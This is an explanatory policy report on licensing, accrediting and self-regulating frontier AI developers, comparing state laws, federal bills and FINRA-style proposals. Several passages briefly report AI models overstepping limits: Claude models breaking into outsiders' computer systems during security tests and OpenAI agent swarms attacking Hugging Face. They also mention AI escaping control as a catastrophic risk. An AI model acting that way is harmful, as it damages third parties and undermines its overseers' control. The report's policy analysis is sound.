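# Licensing and accrediting frontier AI developers, and how one firm's failure affects the others

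## What licensing, accreditation and certification of AI developers mean

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Licensing would require each of these companies to get permission from a public authority before it trains or releases a model. Accreditation and certification are less strict than licensing. An outside body vouches for a company, or for the people who inspect it, and the company can often operate without the endorsement. OpenAI publicly called for the licensing of powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by a Washington think tank. As of December 2026, no American statute requires a developer to hold a license, though three states regulate developers in other ways and several members of Congress want to go further.

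Licensed companies also become an identifiable group, so when one fails, outsiders may think less of the rest. The merits of a licensing scheme depend on whether its entry test works and, separately, on whether this shared blame makes companies safer.

### Four kinds of approval

A license is permission from a public authority that a firm must have to carry on an activity. For example, a company that wants to take deposits from the public needs a bank charter and can lose it. Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington state, modeled her National AI Charter Act on national banks. She released it as a framework in October 2026 and has not yet introduced it as a bill. Congress itself would have to authorize any AI company valued at $1 billion or more, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Smaller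 companies would apply to a new federal authority. Charters would need new approval every ten years, and executives would sign safety certifications each quarter under penalty of perjury.

Model approval is permission to release one model. Medicines are regulated this way. A drug company with fifty years of safe products still needs the regulator's approval for its next one. Jayapal's framework requires both a charter for the company and federal approval for each high-risk system before release. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act relies on model approval. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls it a licensing regime for advanced models. This usage is common in the press, but it blurs the difference between approving a model and chartering a company, since a regulator can assess one without assessing the other.

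Certification is an assessor's statement that a firm or product meets a standard. Many factories, for example, hold a certificate under ISO 9001, an international standard for quality management. A factory without one can still sell its products, although some customers will buy elsewhere. The assessor has power over the factory only because of those customers, unless a government makes the certificate compulsory, in which case it functions as a license.

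Accreditation is formal recognition that an organization is competent to do a particular kind of work. A specialist body accredits a medical laboratory after checking its staff, instruments and procedures, so a hospital can rely on the laboratory's blood tests without inspecting it. In the AI debate, some people use the word for developers and others for the assessors who check developers, which causes confusion. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually known as SB 315, requires each large developer to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor must have demonstrated competence and access to people with expertise in the safety of frontier models, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer chooses the auditor, and no agency accredits auditors beforehand. A draft federal bill that Anthropic has shared with members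 of Congress would have outside evaluators register with the Department of Commerce, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). How much registration adds depends on whether the department could reject applicants.

### The firm, the training run and the release

A license, accreditation or certification can apply to the company, the training of a model or the model's release, and that choice determines what an official can examine.

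Rules on the firm cover its ownership, management and staff. Under Jayapal's framework, a company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems but not both, and its board would include a technical safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate. An authority that can withdraw a company's charter can stop all of its models at once, but a company with a good board can still train a dangerous model.

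Rules on the training run apply before the model exists. California came close to adopting such a rule in 2024 with SB 1047, which the legislature passed and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the bill covered models costing at least $100 million in computing power to train and required their developers to set up governance programs before training began. The analysis described the targeted models as "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". The difficulty with such rules is that an official can examine a company's plans, security and people before training, but has no model to test.

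A rule on release applies only once there is a model to release. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature first passed contained such a rule, as Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains. It forbade a large developer to deploy a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 people killed or seriously hurt, or damage of $1 billion or more. The developer would have made the first judgment itself, because the rule didn't require an agency's approval. The final law omits this rule.

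Release rules also have a gap, because a company can use a model internally for months before anyone outside sees it. The three state laws enacted so far (California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315) all define deployment as making a model available to a third party, so a model used only by the developer's own staff doesn't count as deployed. To cover that case, each law requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless the developer arranges another schedule. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its behavior, bypasses release rules too.

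### Who counts as a frontier developer

Lawmakers want to reach perhaps a dozen companies and leave everybody else alone. They have used three yardsticks: computing power, revenue and spending.

All three state laws define a frontier developer as anyone who trains a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. An operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Ten thousand chips, each doing 10^15 operations a second nonstop, would need about 116 days to reach 10^26.

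The laws then class a frontier developer as "large" if it and its affiliates had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Most of the serious duties apply only to large developers. A smaller frontier developer must publish basic facts about each new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the civil penalties in all three laws apply only to large developers, which weakens these duties.

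Computing power is an appealing measure because a company can work it out before training starts, but it measures an input rather than what the model can do. Better methods let a later model do the same things with fewer operations, and the laws do not count the computing that a model uses when it answers questions, which can also improve its performance. A measure based on computing power can also miss capable models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. The small model picks up much of the large one's ability at a fraction of the cost. According to the National Law Review, the RAISE Act as New York's legislators first passed it also covered any model distilled from a frontier model at a computing cost of more than $5 million. The final text left out that clause too.

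California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future, and that the state may then need further legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA's online archive of AI laws). SB 53 also requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027. The department must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can verify this. Those criteria will tend to keep computing power in the definitions, because nobody knows for certain what a model can do until after its training.

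A revenue test has different flaws. A start-up with billions from investors and nothing yet to sell could train a model well past 10^26 operations and still avoid the duties of a large developer. The test also uses the previous calendar year's revenue, so a company whose sales took off in February would not legally count as large until the following January. And it counts revenue of every kind, so a car manufacturer with one very large AI model would qualify on its car sales.

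Anthropic's proposed rules would cover a start-up with little revenue by counting spending as well. They would apply to a developer of very large models if its yearly revenue from AI passed $500 million or its yearly budget for AI research passed $1 billion. They would miss developers that stay below both thresholds by spending little, and there will be more of those as computing gets cheaper. SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act both used a training cost threshold of $100 million. A fixed threshold like this covers less each year, because the cost of the same training run eventually falls below it. Research spending is also hard for an outsider to verify, because the company decides what to classify as research in its accounts.

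The European Union's AI Act sets a lower computing threshold than the American bills and, as CSIS notes, lets the authorities designate smaller models directly if they pose a systemic risk. This allows the Act to cover distilled models and developers that use little compute, but it gives officials discretion that a fixed threshold would not. Jayapal's framework instead uses a company's market value and does not yet define "AI company".

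### A group that outsiders can name

Collective reputation is what outsiders believe about a firm because of the group it belongs to. A tourist who falls ill after eating at one stall in a night market will probably avoid the neighboring stalls too, because they can't tell which cooks are careful. Politicians reason in the same way. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that in December 2026, after a Senate hearing about the relationship between Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, and a suspected Chinese spy, Senator Elizabeth Warren said the chip maker was an example of how tech billionaires cannot reliably police themselves. She drew a conclusion about the heads of other companies from one man's conduct.

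Warren's category, "tech giant CEOs", was loose, and people can disagree about who belongs in it. Licensing creates a much clearer category, with a list of holders whom a public body has judged fit. If a licensed developer causes a disaster, people have a reason to doubt the test that all the others passed too. Even without licenses, New York and Illinois will have lists, because both laws require the state to publish the names of large developers that have registered. These lists should carry less weight, since the state will not have judged the developers on them.

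### The law in December 2026

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 53 as the country's first frontier AI safety law. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed on July 6 with SB 315, which both OpenAI and Anthropic approved of, according to Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*.

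All three laws address catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The laws' duties on large developers compare as follows.

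| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Registration from January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Registration | No | Every two years | Every year |
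| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Highest penalty under the main provisions | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

A safety framework is a developer's own account of how it tests for catastrophic risks and what it does about them. The state can seek a penalty if the developer fails to follow it. Akerman, a law firm, compares the Illinois approach to securities law, under which a company must disclose the facts about its shares and buyers decide whether the shares are worth buying. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, defends compulsory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Audit requirements were harder to enact than disclosure requirements. California's legislators added an audit duty to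 SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before passing the bill, and New York's dropped theirs after fierce opposition. Of the three states, only Illinois requires an audit.

Registration looks most like a license. The bill that the New York State Senate (2026) printed to settle the final form of the RAISE Act bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file, and SB 315 has nearly the same wording. But the statement covers only names, addresses, owners and contact details, not safety, and neither law gives officials a ground for refusing it. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company in scope.

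There is no equivalent federal statute. In September 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that relies largely on internal and external auditors, and the White House has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire the external ones. Three proposals in Congress would go much further: the MONITOR Act, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, and a revised FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator within the Department of Commerce that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Only the MONITOR Act would require approval before any advanced model is released, which Hashim and colleagues think would formalize the Trump administration's current practice. Anthropic's draft bill is narrower. It would require the department to persuade a federal judge to halt a model, and it would override some state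 rules.

None of this is likely to become law before the new Congress sits in January 2027. Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Both majorities fall short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, and Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) identifies openings for bipartisan bills but calls their scope and timing uncertain. The states may well act sooner, since Democrats took full control of six more of them in November.

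## The case for a government license

Most companies answer for harm after they have caused it. If a chemical plant explodes, its owner compensates the neighbors, usually through an insurer, and that prospect gives the owner a reason to maintain the plant. The economist Jeffrey Sachs thinks this arrangement fails for frontier AI. In an op-ed for Common Dreams in October 2026, he pointed out that insurance, bonds and compensation funds all depend on somebody being able to pay for the damage later, and nobody can pay for a catastrophe that threatens humanity as a whole. Under company law, he added, shareholders can lose no more than they put in, and the state grants them that privilege on the premise that insurance or regulation will deal with the harm their firm does to others. Where neither does, shareholders keep the gains while the public bears a risk it never agreed to. Sachs concludes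 that the only remedy is regulation in advance, by an authority that can also order a halt.

Outsiders also have trouble telling a careful developer from a careless one. A customer can see whether a model writes good code, but not whether the company tested its ability to help with pathogens or how many employees could copy its weights. *Certified Safe* (2024), a report that designs an approval scheme for AI, argues that competition rewards companies for skimping on safety. It cites a 2024 *Washington Post* article reporting that OpenAI pressed its safety team to rush tests to meet a launch date. An approval rule shifts the burden of proof to developers, who can't legally sell a model without evidence that it is safe. Economists make a similar case for minimum standards in any market where buyers can't judge quality.

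Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, gave technical reasons for acting early. New abilities can appear in a model without warning, and users may go on discovering them long after release. Determined users may get around safeguards that stop ordinary ones. Models can also spread beyond their developer's control. In February 2023 Meta announced its LLaMA model and let researchers apply for the weights. Within a week people had posted copies on several websites. A fine could punish such a leak but couldn't recover the copies.

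American drug law changed only after a disaster. In 1937 a company shipped 633 crates of a liquid medicine after testing its flavor, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity. The medicine contained a poison used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. Congress responded in 1938 with a law that required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. *Certified Safe* uses this history as a warning about AI, but the comparison may understate the danger. Federal inspectors could travel the country and collect the remaining 234 gallons of the medicine, whereas no one could recall every copy of a leaked model.

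Anderljung and colleagues reserved licensing for activities where evidence points to large-scale harm and other rules look inadequate. They did not claim that the models of 2023 needed a license, and they warned that premature rules could become fixed before anyone understood the technology. Several of them worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, which such a license would probably cover. Evidence of danger has grown since then. Anthropic has reported four incidents in which Claude models broke into outsiders' computer systems during security tests, according to The Korea Times' *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026). Swarms of OpenAI agents also attacked Hugging Face, an AI platform, according to Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* None of these incidents was a catastrophe, but they showed that models can harm organizations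 other than their developers. It is harder to judge whether lighter rules are inadequate, because the state laws are too new to have much of a record.

### From the hearings of 2023 to the share offerings of 2026

Licensing had prominent backers in Washington in 2023. In April Jason Matheny, the head of the research organization RAND, told a Senate committee that the country needed "a licensing regime" and guarantees of security before anyone deployed a powerful model. He wanted to stop developers from sharing such models freely around the world, where America's competitors could obtain them. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the Senate that his company supported risk assessments before deployment as part of the kind of licensing common in other high-risk industries. In September Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework that made a license conditional on risk management,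 testing before deployment, data governance and the reporting of harmful incidents. The licensing body they proposed would also have been able to audit applicants.

Congress never enacted the framework. Matheny and the two senators spoke in 2023, and their positions may have changed since. Altman's recent commitments have been voluntary, and OpenAI needs no one's permission to carry them out. According to the Hindustan Times, in September 2026 he postponed OpenAI's share offering, saying that safety made it a bad time to go public, and promised to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access for outside evaluators.

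Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has called for binding rules. In June 2026 his company wanted governments to regulate models at least as seriously as cars, airplanes and drugs, according to Newcomer's *David Sacks' Warning About Anthropic Regulatory Pleas Misses the Mark*. That comparison doesn't settle whether a model would need approval before release, because in the United States a new drug or a new type of airplane needs federal approval before anyone can sell it, while carmakers certify their own vehicles. Anthropic's draft bill is closer to the treatment of cars, since the Department of Commerce would have to persuade a judge to halt a model.

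Sachs wants Congress to require every frontier developer to get a federal license before it can offer shares to the public. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share offerings, can delay an offering but can't block one on the grounds that the business is dangerous. Sachs worries that selling shares to the public will make it harder for a developer to stop training. Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade, and it can't cancel about 80% of that, or roughly $414 billion. A company with such bills and quarterly targets has a strong incentive to keep training, even if its own safety researchers want to stop. Once pension funds own the shares, millions of households will also have a financial stake in continued training. Sachs's license would therefore include a power to pause training or deployment that no computing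 contract could override.

His requirement would also cover frontier work at companies that are already publicly traded, such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. But it wouldn't cover developers that stay private, because it applies only to companies that sell shares to the public. OpenAI, which has decided to postpone its public offering, wouldn't be covered for as long as it stayed private.

Others have responded to the same offerings with different demands. The writer Naomi Klein and the comedian Ilana Glazer want policymakers to block the offerings altogether, mostly because of the danger to investors and the economy, according to Common Dreams' *Naomi Klein and Illana Glaser Have a Message*. The Korea Times published a milder proposal in November 2026, while Anthropic's offering was pending. It would extend to AI the approach of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law that makes managers assess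 their controls over financial reporting and makes many public companies have an auditor check them. Investors would get audited information about safety controls and could sell their shares in response, but no official would gain the power to refuse a release.

### Licensing the data center, the training run or the release

Anderljung and colleagues distinguish a license to deploy a model from a license to develop one. The deployment license is a form of model approval, which a developer gets by showing that a new model meets safety standards and keeps by continuing to meet them. Under the rules they sketch, restrictions would depend on the model's risks. A developer could release a model with no severe risks without special restrictions. If testers were unsure about the risks, the developer might have to secure the weights and monitor for problems for about a year. A model with both dangerous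 and valuable uses might be available only to customers whose identity the developer had checked. If nobody could contain a severe risk, the developer would have to keep the model in-house and consider deleting it.

Anderljung and colleagues think a deployment license may not be enough if models could cause large-scale harm, because a model can be stolen, tested or used internally before its release. A developer may also keep some models for its own research and never sell them. The incidents with Claude support this argument, since they happened during testing, which a rule on release doesn't cover. Anderljung and colleagues cite two precedents: experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate even for test flights, and the federal program that registers and inspects laboratories holding dangerous pathogens.

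In *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (2024), Smith, a policy analyst at RAND, extends licensing to data centers and uses Microsoft and OpenAI to show how three licenses could fit together. Microsoft would need a license for the data centers where it lets others train frontier models. OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to offer that model to customers. Alternatively, a government could issue a single license with conditions for every stage, or refuse to let a developer deploy a model it had trained carelessly. Controlling only deployment is simpler to run, but it leaves training unsupervised.

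*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, from the advocacy group ControlAI, has the most restrictive plan. It would require a training license for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws. A data center would need a license if it could perform more than 10^17 operations a second. At that speed, reaching 10^25 operations would take more than three years of nonstop work, so the rule would cover many facilities far too small to train a frontier model in a reasonable time. The low threshold makes it harder to split a training run among several unlicensed sites, but it also means many more licenses. Companies building applications on a licensed model would need a license too, with automatic approval if they didn't significantly increase its capabilities.

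ControlAI would also prohibit some systems even for licensed developers. These include AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks, AI that breaks out of its assigned environment, and AI that improves or develops other AI. The last ban would conflict with how developers already work. The Korea Times reports that Claude writes more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code, designs experiments and helps evaluate new models. The version of the plan for countries outside the United States would let the regulator respond to a violation by revoking the developer's licenses, deleting its systems and pursuing it criminally.

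The proposals also differ over who should issue the license. ControlAI prefers an independent, bipartisan commission modeled on the SEC and suggests charging developers fees to pay for it. Smith sees a case for the Department of Commerce, which has experience testing AI and controlling chip exports, and for the Department of Energy, which has national laboratories and experience handling nuclear secrets. He cares less about which agency issues the license than about whether that agency has technical staff, its own computers and the authority to react quickly.

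### One approval scheme, step by step

*Certified Safe* contains the most detailed of these plans, which draws on the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) process for certifying new types of aircraft. A new Federal AI Administration inside the Department of Energy would follow each model through five stages.

1. While planning the model, the developer consults the agency informally and reports how much computing power it expects to use. Below 10^26 operations the process normally ends here, although the agency can make an exception for a smaller model with an unusual design.

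2. Before training, the developer applies for authorization to a board of independent machine-learning experts and senior officials. It describes the model and its intended use, gives a training schedule, and shows that its safety measures and data centers are adequate. It must also forecast what the model will be able to do at set points during training. The board pays most attention to these forecasts, because they determine how much security the project needs. If it can't confirm that they are reasonable, it will probably refuse, and the developer may not train the model.

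3. During training, the developer tests saved copies of the unfinished model against its forecasts. Suppose it predicted a score of 60% to 70% on a biology test by the halfway point and the model scores 85%. The developer must then revise its later forecasts, and it may have to tighten security. The board can stop the training if the surprise is large enough. Meanwhile the agency draws up the requirements for release, and the developer plans an experiment for each of them.

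4. After training, the developer carries out the experiments and argues that the model meets every requirement. The agency gets full access to the model, repeats a sample of the experiments and can run others of its own. If the board isn't satisfied, it can ask for more evidence or find that the model fails as it stands. The developer may then change the model or propose a narrower use. When the board does approve, it writes down the permitted conditions, and any other deployment is illegal.

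5. After release, the developer keeps testing the model, reports harmful incidents and admits inspectors. The approval doesn't expire, but the agency can suspend or revoke it, or fine the developer.

A refusal at the fourth stage seldom has to end the project. A developer that alters its model has to repeat a large share of the tests, so it will often find it easier to accept a narrower use. For example, a model that failed the requirements for a public chatbot might pass for use by a few trusted laboratories. The developer mainly loses time, which matters when it is racing competitors. But a patient applicant can keep reapplying, and the board has to be willing to refuse it each time.

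*Certified Safe* argues that the scheme is practical because few models would exceed the threshold and developers already work in roughly these stages. Planning the tests during the months of training would also save time. The paper predicts that consumers would learn from approvals which products they can trust, an idea drawn from work by political scientist Daniel Carpenter and his colleagues.

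Deciding which tests the model must pass is harder. The FAA can require a two-engine airplane to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2% at certain points after takeoff, and an official can measure whether it does. Nobody has an equally firm figure for a model that must not help anyone build a weapon. *Certified Safe* lists writing complete requirements and designing experiments that really test them among the main obstacles to its own scheme. Anderljung and colleagues wanted governments to invest in such tests before imposing strict licensing, and in 2024 Smith described the science of evaluating AI as still in its infancy.

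### What an applicant would have to show

The scheme in *Certified Safe* assesses models and covers little about their developers. A developer's experience affects how closely the board monitors it, but the board doesn't examine its finances or directors. Other proposals do assess the company. Together they include five kinds of entry requirement, though none develops all five.

| Requirement | Who asks for it | Reason | What an official can check before the firm builds anything |
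|---|---|---|---|
| Security of model weights | Anderljung and colleagues, Smith, *Certified Safe* | A thief gets the model without paying to train it and can ignore every condition on its release | Data centers, access controls, measures against disloyal staff |
| Safety tests | All the licensing proposals, in some form | Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly | Only the plan for the tests and the forecasts of what they will find |
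| Governance, such as risk assessments, incident registers and shutdown procedures | Anderljung and colleagues, Blumenthal and Hawley, ControlAI | A developer needs to notice danger and be ready to stop | Written procedures and who is responsible for them |
| Financial capacity | Sachs | The public would otherwise bear the cost of an accident | Insurance policies and money set aside |
| Responsible managers | Sachs, Jayapal | Executives who may pay personally have a reason to listen to safety staff | Past conduct and qualifications |

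Financial capacity is the easiest requirement to verify. Sachs wants insurance and compensation funds in proportion to the plausible harm. He also argues that nobody can pay for a catastrophe, but the two positions are consistent if the money is for lesser disasters, such as a cyberattack that shuts several hospitals for a week. An insurer would also have its own reason to inspect the developer before selling it a policy. A much larger disaster would exhaust the fund, and the public would depend on the other requirements.

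An official can inspect a data center before any training begins. *Certified Safe* proposes letting the agency certify data centers in advance for models up to a given level of risk, based on the kind of attacker they could withstand. The report cites RAND researchers who found existing security insufficient and doubted whether even heavy spending could keep out the best-equipped states. A developer might therefore meet the strictest available standard and still have its model stolen by a foreign intelligence service.

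The requirement for managers is the least developed. Sachs would make executives and directors civilly and criminally liable if they certified a model as safe without due care or overrode safety findings. Jayapal's quarterly certifications under penalty of perjury rely on a similar threat. Both measures punish people who are already in charge, whereas a test of fitness would examine them before they took the job, as bank regulators do with people who want to run a new bank. None of these proposals explains what should disqualify someone from running an AI developer.

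A developer's governance is hard to judge from documents. A shutdown procedure may name the person who can stop a training run, but officials can't tell from it whether that person would do so a week before a launch. They can examine an established developer's past decisions, but a new company has no track record and no model to test, so its application consists largely of promises and forecasts. Anderljung and colleagues suggest subsidies to help smaller companies with the cost of compliance, but these wouldn't make up for the missing track record.

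The certificate for experimental aircraft offers a way around this. It lets a builder fly an unproven machine to gather evidence, under restrictions that include carrying no paying passengers. A development license could do the same for a new AI company. The regulator would license the company based on its security, finances and staff, and would judge each model once it existed.

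## The case for private bodies under government supervision

Licensing works only if officials can interpret a developer's test results and judge whether the tests were any good. Few people can do that, and many of them work for the developers. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, puts the pay of a high-quality AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year and notes that Congress doesn't pass laws that let civil servants earn that much. Congress also rarely revises technical laws as quickly as AI changes. A rule that suited GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, would have needed heavy revision for GPT-4 three years later.

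Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, shares this worry. He thinks it is futile to write perfect rules and freeze them, because AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law (Fathom, 2026). Both he and Thomas want private experts to do the technical work while a public agency authorizes and supervises them, but Thomas wants one organization that every frontier developer must join, while Fathom wants several that compete.

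Thomas concedes that Congress could give an ordinary agency the same advantages by exempting it from civil-service pay scales and funding it with industry fees. But he argues that Congress has never given a regulator all of these powers, while it has repeatedly created supervised private bodies, including for securities, the electricity grid and horse racing. This argument is about what Congress is likely to pass, and it doesn't show that private experts would judge a model better than public experts paid the same.

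### One organization that every developer must join

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. No brokerage can trade securities without joining it, and more than 3,000 firms belong. Industry fees give it a budget of $1.3 billion, almost as large as that of the SEC, the government agency that supervises it. Lawyers call this kind of body a self-regulatory organization.

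In *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, Thomas (2026) describes several ways the SEC controls FINRA. The SEC sets conditions for FINRA's board, which currently must have a majority of directors from outside the industry. It can also reject or change FINRA's rules. A minor change takes effect at once, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse it. A wholesale revision goes through public comment first and often takes a few months. FINRA inspects its members and can fine them, suspend them or permanently bar them from the business. A broker who objects can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

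Thomas wants a similar organization for AI mainly because competition tempts developers to skimp on safety. They can't easily agree to test their models for longer, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Thomas blames competition for Anthropic's decision in early 2026 to abandon a safety guarantee for new models, which the company explained by saying its competitors were "blazing ahead". A statute could bind every developer to the same rules and exempt their cooperation on safety from antitrust law.

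Any company with a model trained with at least 10^26 operations would have to join. The supervising agency would set this threshold and eventually replace it with a test of what models can do. Thomas doesn't want the organization to decide who must join, since established members would have an interest in choosing criteria that suit them. The agency could also require a company to join if it had plainly arranged its affairs to escape the rules.

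Any company with a large model would therefore have to join. The organization would test each model but wouldn't examine a company's fitness before admitting it, though the authority in Jayapal's charter plan might. It would have power over companies because they couldn't leave.

### Who would sit on the board

In April 2026, Thomas proposed a board with a seat for every member company, plus independent directors. By July he thought that separate seats would make the board too large and help individual companies push for rules that hurt their rivals. He proposed instead that developers elect a smaller group of industry governors, and that independent governors outnumber that group by two or three. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry.

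A new independent governor would need the support of a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the sitting independents. The supervising agency could veto the choice, but the industry would still have a good deal of influence over the people who are supposed to restrain it. A candidate who had publicly called for a halt to training, for example, would struggle to win the developers' votes. Thomas accepts this drawback because he wants governors whom the whole industry respects.

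Thomas also wants to protect the board from the White House. He no longer sees much difference in independence among agencies, because the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* lets the president dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will. Governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. The president could still influence the organization through the agency that approves its rules.

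### From a rule to a penalty

Technical staff would draft the rules, with help from specialists on loan from the developers, and the board would vote on them. The supervising agency would then have to approve each rule, because under the Constitution a private body can't make binding law by itself. Thomas worries that the organization would write only the minimum the statute requires. The agency could therefore ask for a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and impose its own if the organization's response was inadequate. To keep the agency from taking over the drafting, Thomas would limit the subjects on which it could change a rule, require it to give reasons, and let courts review disputes.

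In Thomas's example of a possible rule, a developer whose new model scores above a set threshold on a test of biological risk must run a specified list of further tests and submit the results before release. If the results are poor, the developer must reduce the danger or keep the model off the market. If it releases the model without finishing the process, the organization can suspend the model and fine the developer. If the organization does nothing, the supervising agency can go to court itself.

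The organization's inspectors would work separately from the people who design the tests. They would follow a model from the choice of training data to its use by customers. Models for the developer's own staff would also have to pass the tests. This is much stricter on internal use than the state laws, which require only summaries of the developer's own risk assessments.

Most disputes would end in a settlement that fixes the problem. The organization would impose lighter penalties, such as extra tests or closer monitoring, and mostly leave large fines and the suspension of released models to the agency. A developer could appeal to the board, then to the agency and then to a federal court. Under the April version, a developer could lose the right to operate in extreme cases. Membership would therefore work much like a license, except that a company would get it automatically and could lose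 it only through misconduct.

Thomas would also license some individuals. Each developer would name safety officers, and those who sign off on required tests might need a license from the organization. They would keep the license when they changed jobs, as an actuary keeps a professional qualification. An officer who refused to approve a model might lose her job, but she would still have her license and colleagues at other companies. The officers would also form a committee that could warn the board directly.

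A levy on companies that sell computing power would fund the organization, and those companies would pass the cost on to their customers. In April Thomas had proposed charging developers fees. The levy would raise money from the use of foreign and freely downloadable models on American computers, and it would reduce any developer's influence over the budget. Foreign developers would have to follow the rules but couldn't vote on them. A cloud company could offer a foreign developer's closed model only if the organization had certified the American version.

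### Google, Hassabis and the Treasury

The idea spread quickly in the summer of 2026, partly because the government had started to improvise. After Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, the Department of Commerce imposed export controls that forced the company to disable it. The White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. The government lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations. Thomas believes neither side thought this was a good way to regulate.

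In June Google published a paper proposing a body with FINRA's structure, which it called a "FARO". Google wanted the rules to cover foreign models. In the long run, each country would test its own companies' models and accept other countries' approvals. In July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published a personal essay in favor of a standards body that the industry would fund and the federal government would supervise. He told Axios that he wanted it working before the end of the year.

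Hassabis imagined winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, on the board. Thomas thinks staff would do the technical work, while board members would need judgment and experience in standing up to managers. He finds these qualities more often in activist investors than in eminent academics.

Days after the essay, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent regulator of frontier AI that would resemble FINRA and report to the SEC. The SEC has more experience than anyone in supervising self-regulatory organizations, but Thomas doubts that it could judge tests for cyberattacks or biological weapons, because it lacks the technical staff and the arrangements for handling secrets.

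In its own paper, also from June, OpenAI favored building on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing center within the Department of Commerce. Thomas wanted an entirely new agency in April, but by July he thought one could take years to set up and had come to a view similar to OpenAI's. He would separate CAISI's testing of unreleased models from its work on technical standards and turn the testing part into the supervising agency. Anthropic's June paper used financial thresholds to define which companies its proposal would cover, whereas Thomas starts with computing power.

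Thomas found a common weakness in the proposals for a self-regulatory organization. They all called for models to meet certain standards before release, but none specified who would check or what would happen if a developer disputed the result.

At the end of July the Bessent plan was with Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. A compulsory organization would need an act of Congress, and Congress has not passed one. President Trump's September accord with the companies is voluntary. Thomas had suggested that the president could begin without Congress by using the Defense Production Act, which allows some agreements between competitors, to sponsor a voluntary organization. The government could then buy AI only from companies that followed its standards.

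### Whether developers would control their own regulator

Critics of self-regulation fear that the industry will capture the organization that regulates it and write rules for its own convenience. Finance offers some evidence for this. A 1994 scandal revealed that dealers had avoided quoting prices in "odd eighths", which kept their margins wide. The SEC then required seats for the public on governing boards. After Bernie Madoff's fraud, FINRA also created an office for whistleblowers. Thomas takes these cases as lessons for a new organization, and expects a dozen AI developers to be easier to watch than thousands of brokers. But each developer would be far more powerful than a typical brokerage.

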